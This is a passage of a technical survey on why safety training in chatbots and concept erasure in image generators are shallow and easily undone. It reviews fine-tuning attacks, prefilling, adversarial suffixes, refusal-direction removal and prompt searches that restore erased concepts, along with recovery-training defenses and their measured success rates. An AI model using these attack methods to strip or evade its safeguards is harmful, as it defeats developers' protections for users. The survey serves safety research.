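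| Smallest sufficient edit: training stops once the model passes the safety test | Harmful knowledge stays, and a small change keeps it out of answers | The concept stays, and a small change separates it from its name |
| Opposing gradients: fine-tuning pushes the weights against the safety training | Some harmless data do more damage than others, depending on their gradients | The same |
| Leftover ability: pretraining taught the harmful content and safety training left it in place | Harmful answers return without harmful examples, and filtering the pretraining data prevents this | The same for pictures |

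These explanations can all be true at once because they answer different questions. The order of generation and the smallest edit may explain why safety training ends up shallow. Opposing gradients may explain how fine-tuning undoes that training, and leftover ability may explain why unsafe behavior can return at all. Leftover ability combined with a small edit best fits the results in both text and images, while the order of generation matters mainly in text.

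### The order of generation

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow safety to the token-by-token loss, whichever training method uses it. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to how predictable an answer becomes once it has begun. Bach and colleagues' explanation has no obvious counterpart in a diffusion model, because each training update scores the noise prediction for an image at only one randomly chosen noise level, so early steps receive no extra gradient from later ones.

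Predictability works better as an explanation for both text and images. LLaDA also trains on randomly chosen levels of masking, but its safety training still had the most effect in the early steps, when little of the answer was visible. An image generator similarly relies less on the prompt once the picture has taken shape, so an erasure method that works through the prompt can change less from then on.

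Generation order cannot be the main reason that image erasure is shallow. UCE calculates its edit directly and applies the same altered weights at every denoising step, so no training process could have favored the early steps. Yet after a ten-step start, the UCE model finished most images as the erased concept. The gradient-ascent model finished almost none that way, even though it generates images in the same order.

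### A small edit that passes the test

Developers want a model that stops producing harmful outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Many training methods limit other changes through a KL penalty, a loss that preserves ordinary images, or a small number of updates. If a narrow change is enough to pass the safety test, nothing in training favors a broader one.

*DeShortcut-Align* proposes a mechanism for shallow safety in language models. Refusals in training data are nearly identical, so a model can learn to produce them from superficial features of a request. These features give a cleaner training signal than the request's meaning, and the model learns them faster. Once the model can predict the refusals from these features, little error is left to train anything deeper.

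In a simple case, the model's output is $a+b$, where $a$ comes from superficial features and $b$ from deeper ones, and the target is 1. Both grow in proportion to the remaining error $e=1-a-b$, but $a$ grows ten times as fast. Both stop changing when the error reaches zero, at $a\approx0.91$ and $b\approx0.09$. In mathematics, the right answers vary from problem to problem, so the superficial features cannot fit them all. The error therefore persists, and $b$ keeps growing. *DeShortcut-Align* gives a heuristic analysis of this kind, not a proof about real models.

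If the argument holds for image generators, training toward one stock image should leave more of the concept behind than training toward a different safe picture for each prompt. Liu and colleagues found that training toward a black image worked less well than training toward matched safe pictures, but they measured only how often the models produced unsafe images, not how easily the concept could return. Fine-tuning both versions on the same harmless pictures would test the prediction.

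*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra refusal training, on either 256 examples or about 10,000, until no HEx-PHI request succeeded. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The attack success rate rose to 85.7% for the Llama model trained on 256 refusal examples and to 59.6% for the one trained on about 10,000. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero.

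Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly connects a model's existing representation of harm to refusal, and that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts this connection near the output. Their evidence varies in strength. They converted the activations at each layer into word predictions and found that, after fine-tuning, refusal words still gained support through the later layers, but compliant words gained more. This suggests that the model still recognizes requests it should refuse.

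They also copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a normalization and the output matrix come after the final layer. Copying that activation is therefore almost the same as copying the prediction, and the figure would be high wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

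Forcing the answer to start with an apology lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.12% in the model with 10,000 refusal examples, and from 85.7% to 34.85% in the one with 256. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that safety knowledge survives. But a forced apology also worked on pretrained models with no safety training, so the drop may show only that the model can continue a refusal. The recovery from ten examples is more persuasive, although there is no comparison with how many examples a model without earlier safety training would need.

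Research outside text points the same way. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* examines classifiers trained to forget certain data or classes. Many of the unlearning methods appear to work mainly because the features in the last layer no longer match the part of the network that assigns labels. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) examines image generators after concepts have been erased from them. It works backward from pictures of those concepts to the starting noise that would produce them, and concludes that the models still treat such pictures as plausible outputs.

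The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* extends the argument to fine-tuning. Most unlearning suppresses a behavior while barely changing the weights, so later training can most easily restore the behavior by reconnecting the ability that is still there. UCE does not fit this well, because its small edit usually outlasts ordinary fine-tuning. A small edit therefore predicts what remains in the model better than how soon the behavior will return. The argument does fit the finding that more thorough erasure damaged unrelated concepts, since a developer who wants to spare other abilities has a reason to stop early.

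### When fine-tuning pushes against safety

How soon an ability returns depends on how later training moves the weights. Let $L_s(\theta)$ be a safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests or omits an erased concept, and let $L_f(\theta)$ be the loss on the new data. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta)$$

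For a small step, the change in the safety loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$L_s(\theta')-L_s(\theta)\approx\nabla L_s(\theta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)=-\eta\,\nabla L_s(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_f(\theta)$$

One gradient step on new data changes the safety loss by about minus the learning rate times the inner product of the safety gradient and the new data's gradient. Suppose the safety gradient is $(2,-1)$ and the learning rate is 0.01. If the new data's gradient is $(1,3)$, the inner product is $-1$ and the safety loss rises by about 0.01. If it is $(1,1)$, the inner product is $+1$ and the safety loss falls by about 0.01.

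Under this convention, a negative product means that fine-tuning damages safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same convention, but other papers differ. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) compares new examples with both harmful and safe ones. For the harmful ones, a positive product is bad because learning the new example also makes harmful answers more likely. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) presents an unlearning method that implicitly maximizes the product of the forgetting and retaining gradients, so that a step toward one goal also serves the other.

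Aladawi and colleagues write that fine-tuning undoes erasure when its gradient has a positive product with the gradient of the unlearning loss. If erasure minimizes that loss, the sign is wrong, because a positive product would mean that fine-tuning strengthens the erasure. The condition is correct if the loss is instead low when the model draws the concept well.

The formula applies to any model trained by gradient descent, so in one sense it covers text and images equally. With very small steps the changes add up, so if the safety loss has risen by the end of training, the product must have been negative at some step. This describes the damage but doesn't explain it, because a useful explanation also has to predict which harmless data will damage safety the most.

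Some published measurements are less informative than they seem. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* found that the product stayed negative throughout training, but a quarter of the new data in that experiment was harmful. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that gradients from aligned and misaligned examples were often at right angles or negatively correlated, but it subtracted the average gradient before comparing them, which tends to put two groups on opposite sides of zero.

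*Follow the Gradient* (2026) provides a better test because it starts from an ordinary instruction dataset, Tulu 3. Removing the 20% of examples whose gradients were most aligned with unsafe responses lowered the success of an adversarial-suffix attack by up to 22% on Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. This worked better than having a language model judge which examples were unsafe. The removed examples included failed attempts to run tools and arithmetic word problems, which a filter for harmful content would probably not flag.

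Guo and colleagues tested the opposite case by training on the examples that should conflict least with safety. They used two methods to select these examples. One ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, and the other came from earlier research. The table gives attack success rates for versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 100 examples.

| Extra refusal training | Random examples | Least conflict, gradient ranking | Least conflict, earlier method |
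|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples with little conflict usually helped, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. The experiment rules out the idea that a few unusual examples cause all the damage. The gradients may still have opposed each other, because the chosen examples had the least conflict only relative to the rest of Alpaca, and gradients change once training begins.

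### Damage that the first step does not reveal

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how data that look harmless at the outset could still do damage. They assume that safety training has reached its optimum. The safety gradient is then zero, so the first-order formula predicts no damage from any data at all. The next term in the expansion takes over:

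$$L_s(\theta^*+\Delta\theta)-L_s(\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the safety-trained model, $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in its weights, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's safe answers. The term can never be negative, so moving the weights either way along a sensitive direction does harm. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity.

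The new data might start by pushing the weights in directions that barely affect safety. But the push changes as the weights move. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, then after training for a time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3)$$

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions completely while the second bends the path toward them. Movement in those directions then grows with $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of the movement, and therefore with $t^4$, so training twice as long would do 16 times as much damage. If the gradient pointed partly into the sensitive directions from the start, the movement would grow with $t$ and the damage with $t^2$, so doubling the time would multiply the damage by four.

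The proof covers a short initial period and applies only if the path bends toward the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues could not measure that bending in a large model because the calculation takes too much compute. Instead, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how far the final weight changes lay in sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not, but it failed with LoRA. The result supports the formula for damage but does not test the $t^4$ law.

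Guo and colleagues also used Fisher matrices and found that the last layer's sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after benign fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question task. They treat this increase as the source of the fragility. However, they calculated the matrix from the gradients of refusals, and those gradients grow whenever a model becomes less likely to refuse. The increase could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause, although that alone would not explain why it was concentrated in the last layers.

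### The same calculation for an erased concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze a simplified image generator that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix $W$. The noisy image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ is close to 0 at the start of generation. Erasure sets the model's output to zero in the directions that make up the concept, so $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ projects onto those directions. If $\Sigma_t$ is the average of $x_tx_t^{\top}$, the gradient of the ordinary noise-prediction loss is

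$$\nabla_W L=2\left(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right)$$

Projecting this onto the concept's directions removes the first term:

$$P_C\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

The gradient is not zero, so fine-tuning starts to change the erased part of the model. The gradient is largest in the early, noisy steps. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap between the erased directions and the gradients of the new data, and argue that any overlap causes some resurgence. In this exact case, the result does not depend on the new images, because the added noise has a component in every direction.

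That would explain why almost any pictures can disturb an erasure, but disturbing the weights does not necessarily restore the concept. Real erasure methods also don't set the output to zero in this way. For example, ESD reverses the prompt's effect, and UCE redirects a word.

The erasure method affects how often an erased concept returns after fine-tuning. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a series of ten related concepts. When the erased concept was a dog, the share of images showing one rose from 18% to 100% with ESD, but only from 0% to 5% with UCE. For a golf ball, it rose from 0% to 54% with ESD and from 1% to 11% with UCE. The fine-tuning procedure was the same, so the new data alone cannot determine what returns. The gradient formula allows for this because the product depends on the erasure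 as well as on the new data.

### How much ability pretraining leaves

If the problem comes from what a model learned in pretraining, removing harmful material from the pretraining data should help. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator from scratch on datasets that differed mainly in their share of unsafe pictures.

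The generator has 1.2 billion weights and a text encoder that stays fixed during training. Most of the datasets contained about 8 million AI-generated images. The researchers tested each model with 10,000 prompts, 90% of them adversarial, and judged the results with a classifier called LlavaGuard.

| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
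| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The share of unsafe training images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. Nearly all of the effect came from the adversarial prompts. With safe prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time.

The 16.6% rate is surprising because that model's training data contained no images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe. To check whether the filter had missed some, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This discarded another 14.7% of the data but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. The rate was higher, at 23.1%, when they trained on filtered photographs from the web instead of AI-generated images.

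The exact level of this floor is uncertain. Across five training runs and five sets of generated images, the model trained on 0% unsafe data averaged 17.7% unsafe output, with single results from 11.4% to 20.1%. The estimate also varied from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on which of four classifiers was used. But all four classifiers flagged more output from the model trained on 1.2% unsafe data than from the 0% model, so the benefit of filtering does not depend on the choice of classifier.

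The text encoder accounts for part of the floor. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to disregard unsafe meanings, lowered the unsafe rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues then tried to find a single direction responsible, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusals. They subtracted the average encoding of 400 safe prompts from that of 400 unsafe ones and removed the resulting direction while the model generated images. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%.

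This result shows that removing the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts is not enough, perhaps because the encoder spreads the information over many directions. It does not rule out the encoder as a cause, since SafeCLIP made a large difference. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining ability to produce unsafe images lies in the denoiser, which can combine parts of safe images into an unsafe one. A model that has learned about people, knives and red liquid may be able to draw a violent scene without training on a violent photograph. Assembling a specific technical procedure from unrelated facts may be harder for a language model, which would make filtering more effective against that kind of harm.

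The effect of unsafe training images also depends on the kind of content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images, but when the unsafe share of the training data rose from 0% to 9.6%, weapon-related output rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images, and nudity in the output rose by 2.4 points. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to the amount of unsafe training data. Leftover ability, in the simple sense that a model reproduces a kind of picture it has seen, therefore explains nudity better than it explains harms that depend on context.

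Fine-tuning raised the 0% model's rate of unsafe output again, from 16.6% to 25.3%, after 20,000 further steps on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. The rates for the other models trained on about 8 million images rose less, by 4.4 to 6.0 points. No one had erased a concept from the 0% model, so fine-tuning could not have brought one back. Friedrich and colleagues think the extra training may have made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, which would also make unsafe prompts work better.

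A general gain of that kind could be mistaken for a failed erasure. Kim and colleagues used an unedited model as a control, which makes this mistake unlikely in their cartoon experiments. Other studies of whether erased concepts return need the same control.

### One attack on both kinds of model

Most comparisons between text and images combine experiments that used different attacks. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one form of reinforcement learning to remove safety training from both language models and image generators. They tested 15 language models with 7 to 20 billion weights. The clearest example is OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which they trained on a single, fairly mild prompt about fake news.

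On a benchmark with 44 categories of harm, the model's attack success rate rose from 13% to 93%. It reached at least 60% in every category, including violent crime and self-harm, which have little to do with the training prompt. On StrongREJECT, the rate rose from zero to only 46%, so the size of the effect depends on the test. The model's scores on tests of general ability changed little.

The image experiments used a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that had been through AlignGuard's safety training. Training this copy on 200 sexual prompts raised the share of unsafe images for other sexual prompts from 56% to nearly 90%, and training on ten prompts had a similar effect. The increase in violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent.

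Russinovich and colleagues suggest that safety training in a chatbot often works like a behavioral switch, and that turning it off exposes everything the model learned in pretraining. Safety training in an image generator may instead partly suppress some concepts, and the model may never have learned others well. Removing the suppression of one concept would then have little effect on the others.

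Other measurements in the single-prompt study suggest that the training does more than switch refusal off. When asked to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, a Gemma 3 model gave an average of 7.97 before the training and 5.96 after it, so the training had changed how the model assessed the requests as well as whether it complied. In Gemma 2, removing the main directions linked to refusal in the original model cut refusals from 100% to 28.6%, while removing those found in the retrained model cut them only to 61.9%. The training seems to have altered the refusal mechanism rather than simply deleting it.

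The contrast with images rests on one old image generator, which had less safety to lose because it was already unsafe more than half the time on the relevant prompts. GPT-OSS-20B lost about 92% of its safe responses, and the image generator lost about three quarters. The text result also used one prompt, while the main image result used 200. The two results had different judges, and for images the same classifier, ImageGuard, supplied the training reward and scored the final results. Some of the increase in unsafe images may therefore come from pictures that ImageGuard flags but another judge would not.

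AlignGuard's separate add-ons may also explain the weak spread, because they may divide its safety training by category from the start. A chatbot, by contrast, refuses in much the same way whatever the request. If this difference is the reason, an image generator trained to give one stock response to every unsafe prompt should lose its safety in all categories at once, while a chatbot with separately trained safeguards for each kind of harm should not. If Russinovich and colleagues are right about missing concepts, either kind of image generator should still have difficulty producing violent images until someone trains it on violence.

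## Training models to recover from an unsafe start

Russinovich and colleagues removed safety training by changing a model's weights. Many other attacks leave the weights unchanged and use the prompt or an unfinished output that the model has to continue. Developers can train a model on such attacks to prepare it for them. This has often meant training language models on answers that have already started to become unsafe, while work on image generators has mostly used prompts that bring back an erased concept.

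### Refusals that begin mid-answer

Suppose a chat model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero but would continue with certainty if that token were already there. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, yet forcing one token is enough to produce it. To close this gap, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that breaks in at that point, often in the middle of a sentence. The training minimizes

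$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful opening. The second trains the model to keep giving its original answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. Half the time they set $k$ to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ was a random number from 1 to 100. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

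| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training also made the chat model diverge more from the base model at later tokens, and it reduced helpfulness only slightly. Judges preferred the chat model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it.

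Protection was weakest against adversarial suffixes, which the training did not include. A suffix may also be harder to recover from because it stays in the prompt and can influence every later token, whereas a prefilled opening only determines how the response begins.

### Longer openings and harder cases

Qi and colleagues tested openings of up to 40 tokens, well within the range they had trained on. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer ones, taken from harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. After a 500-token opening, a Gemma-2-9B chat model with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time on four benchmarks, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. The protection had clearly weakened, although the test looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and would have missed a model that changed course without using one.

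The paper's own defense inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at intervals during an answer, without changing the model's weights. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens on a separate branch, and the program stops the answer if they contain a refusal. In the other, a linear classifier reads the model's internal state at the inserted tokens. After the same 500-token openings, the first version refused 79% to 94% of the time and the second at least 99.7%. The first version also works without access to internal states. Claude Sonnet 4 alone refused less than 25% of the time after 100-token openings, but with this version it refused over 95% of the time after 500-token openings.

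The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. A separate safety model, IBM's Granite Guardian, detected nearly as many of the harmful openings (95.6% to 99.6%) but wrongly flagged 8.6% of those harmless prompts. The classifier is also faster, taking about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of the answer's length, while the separate models tested needed nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. The defense suits hosted services, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the checks, whereas recovery training is built into the model's weights.

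Lyu and colleagues kept the recovery approach but chose harder examples. Their training on inserted harmful spans, which they call adversarial safety alignment, uses the insertion point with the highest score. The score for an unfinished answer $\tau$ is

$$\Phi_\theta(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(h_{\text{next}}\mid\tau)-\max_{r'}\frac{1}{|r'|}\log\pi_\theta(r'\mid\tau)$$

Here $h_{\text{next}}$ is the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $r'$ is one of four short refusals. If the harmful continuation has an average log-probability of $-0.5$ per token and the most likely refusal has $-3.0$, the score is 2.5. At another insertion point the two values might be $-1.0$ and $-1.2$, for a score of 0.2. Training would use the first point, with the ordinary loss on the refusal.

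The same training also made Llama-2-7B-Chat more resistant to attacks on the prompt. On 200 harmful requests, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. For PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, it fell from 7.5% to 1.0%. These figures compare the trained model only with the original, so other kinds of additional refusal training might have produced some of the same gain.

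It is also unclear how much the search for the hardest point contributes, because the version trained on harmful openings differed both in where the harmful text appeared and in having no search. Training on insertions at random points would separate the two effects. Results on other models were mixed. With 75-token prefilled openings, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 10.9% of the time after insertion training and 20.6% after training on openings, but Gemma-2-9b-it did worse after insertion training than after training on openings.

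### Refusing without the refusal direction

A model can recover well from harmful text and still depend on a single refusal direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, address both weaknesses with a method called DeepRefusal. It removes the refusal direction at random places inside the model during training, while the loss still requires a refusal:

$$h'=h-q_l\,m_{l,t}\,(\hat r^{\top}h)\,\hat r$$

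The method randomly sets $q_l$ to 0 or 1 for each layer $l$, and separately sets $m_{l,t}$ to 0 or 1 for each token $t$ in that layer. Each equals 1 with probability $p$, and the method removes the direction only when both are 1. It uses $p=0.5$, so this happens in about a quarter of cases. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in Qi and colleagues' method.

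Xie and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates. The last attack hides the harmful request in a programming task.

| Further training | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed | Adversarial suffix | Request hidden in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% | 24.0% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
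| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Random removal | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Recovery examples barely helped when the refusal direction was missing, and random removal did nothing against prefilling. Training can therefore extend safety further into an answer without increasing the number of internal directions that support it, or the reverse. Only combining the two methods stopped adversarial suffixes, although that test used just 100 prompts.

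The effect of random removal also depended sharply on how often it happened. The attack that removes the refusal direction still worked 73.5% of the time at $p=0.3$, but only 3.3% of the time at $p=0.5$ in this set of runs. Higher values also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. It refused 20.0% of them when trained with recovery examples alone, 28.5% at $p=0.5$, and 49.5% at $p=1$.

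DeepRefusal was less reliable on other models. Removing the refusal direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama-2, and requests hidden in code succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3, the conversation quality score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, while accuracy on general knowledge questions hardly changed.

### Stopping at any masked position

In a diffusion language model, harmful text can appear anywhere in an unfinished answer, so a recovery example needs more than a harmful opening. A2D, Jeung and colleagues' training method for these models, masks a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and trains the model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position. For safe answers, the model learns to predict the original tokens as usual. The masked share ranges from almost none of the answer to all of it, so training covers every stage of denoising.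 RAEC, by contrast, changes only which predictions the sampler keeps.

The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA's chat model on HarmBench. The template attack places harmful text around gaps for the model to fill.

| Attack | Original | Ordinary refusal training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 69.6% | 65.8% | 1.9% |
| Template with gaps | 82.9% | 79.6% | 1.3% |
| PAIR | 77.5% | 65.4% | 12.3% |

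A2D worked whichever order the model used to fill in the answer. The template attack succeeded at most 1.3% of the time in each of the five orders tested, and PAIR succeeded between 8.8% and 22.5% of the time. In a harder test, Jeung and colleagues supplied a harmful answer with one sentence missing. The A2D models almost never filled it in, while every other version of Dream did so more than 60% of the time.

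The end-of-text token suits this purpose because LLaDA already uses it as padding. Instead training the model to predict a common word such as "the" gave similar protection but lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 63.2% to 55.7%. With the end-of-text token, however, the user gets an empty or broken-off answer with no explanation. A2D caused no refusals of short harmless prompts in one test, but on 70 long prompts that only looked harmful, the share LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1%.

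A2D keeps harmful text the model has already generated and leaves the remaining gaps empty, which is enough for safety if the missing parts are the dangerous ones.

### Searching for prompts that restore a concept

Adversarial training for image generators usually looks for weaknesses in the prompt. AdvUnlearn, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternates between attack and erasure. The attack looks for an altered prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model $\theta$ behave as the original $\theta^*$ would if someone asked for the concept $c$:

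$$c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2$$

The method then applies ESD's loss to the prompt it has found, and the cycle repeats 1,000 times. A second loss keeps the model's predictions for 243 harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The results depended heavily on which part was trained. The table shows results for nudity, with attack success measured under UnlearnDiff, an attack not used in training.

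| Method | Trained part | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attack search | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| Attack search and harmless prompts | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Attack search and harmless prompts (AdvUnlearn) | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Plain ESD on the text encoder resisted the attack best but ruined ordinary images. Restoring image quality in AdvUnlearn lowered that resistance somewhat, so its advantage over standard ESD doesn't come from the attack search alone. Training the text encoder with the harmless prompts but no search would show how much the search adds. The search also slows training, which takes about 22 hours on one graphics card at 79 seconds per cycle. A one-step search cuts this to about three and a half hours but raises attack success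 to 28.87%.

AdvUnlearn is weaker against CCE, which isn't limited to real words. CCE brought back nudity in 39.44% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 28%, while UnlearnDiff brought back Van Gogh's style in 2%.

RECE replaces the search with a formula. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from a model edited with UCE and ask which embedding $c'$ would have the same effect on the new cross-attention weights as the concept's embedding $c$ had on the old ones:

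$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$$

In one dimension, suppose the old weight and the embedding are both 1 and the edit has reduced the weight to 0.2. With $\lambda=0$, the solution is $c'=5$, which restores the old output exactly. With $\lambda=0.1$, it is $0.2/(0.04+0.1)\approx1.43$, which restores only 29% of the old output. Gong and colleagues include $\lambda$ because erasing the exact solution badly damages unrelated images. RECE erases the new embedding, solves the problem again, and repeats. To erase nudity, it does this three times, in about three seconds total.

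RECE reduced the number of exposed body parts detected in images from the I2P prompts from 646 to 66, while UCE reduced it to 186. Ring-A-Bell, an attack that doesn't need access to the model, succeeded 13.4% of the time against RECE, down from 33.1% with UCE. UnlearnDiff, which does need access, still succeeded 65.5% of the time, down from 79.6%. RECE's images remained close to the original model's, with an FID of 2.82 compared with 1.82 for UCE. Gong and colleagues calculated FID against the original model's output rather than real photographs, so these scores can't be compared with AdvUnlearn's.

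The starting word also limits what such a search can find. RECE cut detections of female nudity from 204 to 8, but detections of male nudity only from 56 to 10. When Gong and colleagues prompted the original model with only the word "nudity", it drew almost only women. They suggest that the embeddings they derived from that word share this bias.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) first uses adversarial training to collect inputs that restore the concept, then erases it in a single round of fine-tuning that uses other concepts as anchors to limit the damage. According to *SuMa* (2025), STEREO withstands CCE but reduces image quality. SuMa maps the directions that represent a concept onto those of a similar concept, so a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. It reports resistance similar to STEREO's with better images.

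Li and colleagues, in *AEGIS* (2026), also dispute that robustness has to lower image quality. When the update that protects ordinary images conflicts with the erasure, their method removes only the conflicting part of that update. They report lower attack success than earlier methods, with image quality at least as good.

### Two routes into an image generator

These image methods are closer to training a chatbot against adversarial prompts than to training it on recovery examples. They change which inputs the model responds to, as SubDefense does without training, but don't directly teach it what to do once an unsafe picture has begun to form.

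The distinction matters less for a chatbot, because the prompt and the unfinished answer are both text in the same context. One defense that Xie and colleagues used for comparison trains a model against small disturbances to its input. Although it was meant to resist adversarial prompts, it also lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2 from 30.1% to 0.2%. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt and the unfinished picture enter the model separately, so protecting one may not protect the other.

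Some protection carried over in Lu and colleagues' partial-completion test, where RECE and especially STEREO finished fewer images of the erased concept than UCE did. The test did not include AdvUnlearn, which would be informative to add. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so any resistance to a half-finished image would have to come from the encoded prompt. Zhang and colleagues also showed that its trained text encoder works in other generators without further training, lowering attack success on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 95.74% to 16.20%. Because the encoder is so easy to swap, anyone with the weights could presumably put the original back.

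### What a recovery example for images would need

ESD has a gap in its training data much like the one Qi and colleagues describe for reinforcement learning. It trains a model on partly denoised images that the model itself generates during training. Once erasure starts to work, those images contain less and less of the concept, so the model gets little training on unsafe images that are already partly formed. Gradient ascent trains on noised images of the concept itself. This may help explain its low completion rates, although the method's damage to unrelated concepts may also have contributed.

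Chen and colleagues' TRCE comes close to a true recovery method, because it trains on the original model's unfinished unsafe images and pulls the prediction toward the one for a safe prompt. But a safe prompt doesn't guarantee a safe finished image, as UCE's results after a ten-step start showed. So it matters that TRCE also pushes the prediction away from the unsafe one, although this push doesn't specify what the finished image should look like.

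A more direct method would use a matched pair, such as an unsafe image $x^-$ and a version $x^+$ with the same pose and background but with clothes added. Park and colleagues already make pairs like this for DUO. Add noise $\epsilon$ to the unsafe image to get the unfinished picture $x_t$. The noise prediction that would lead from there to the safe image is

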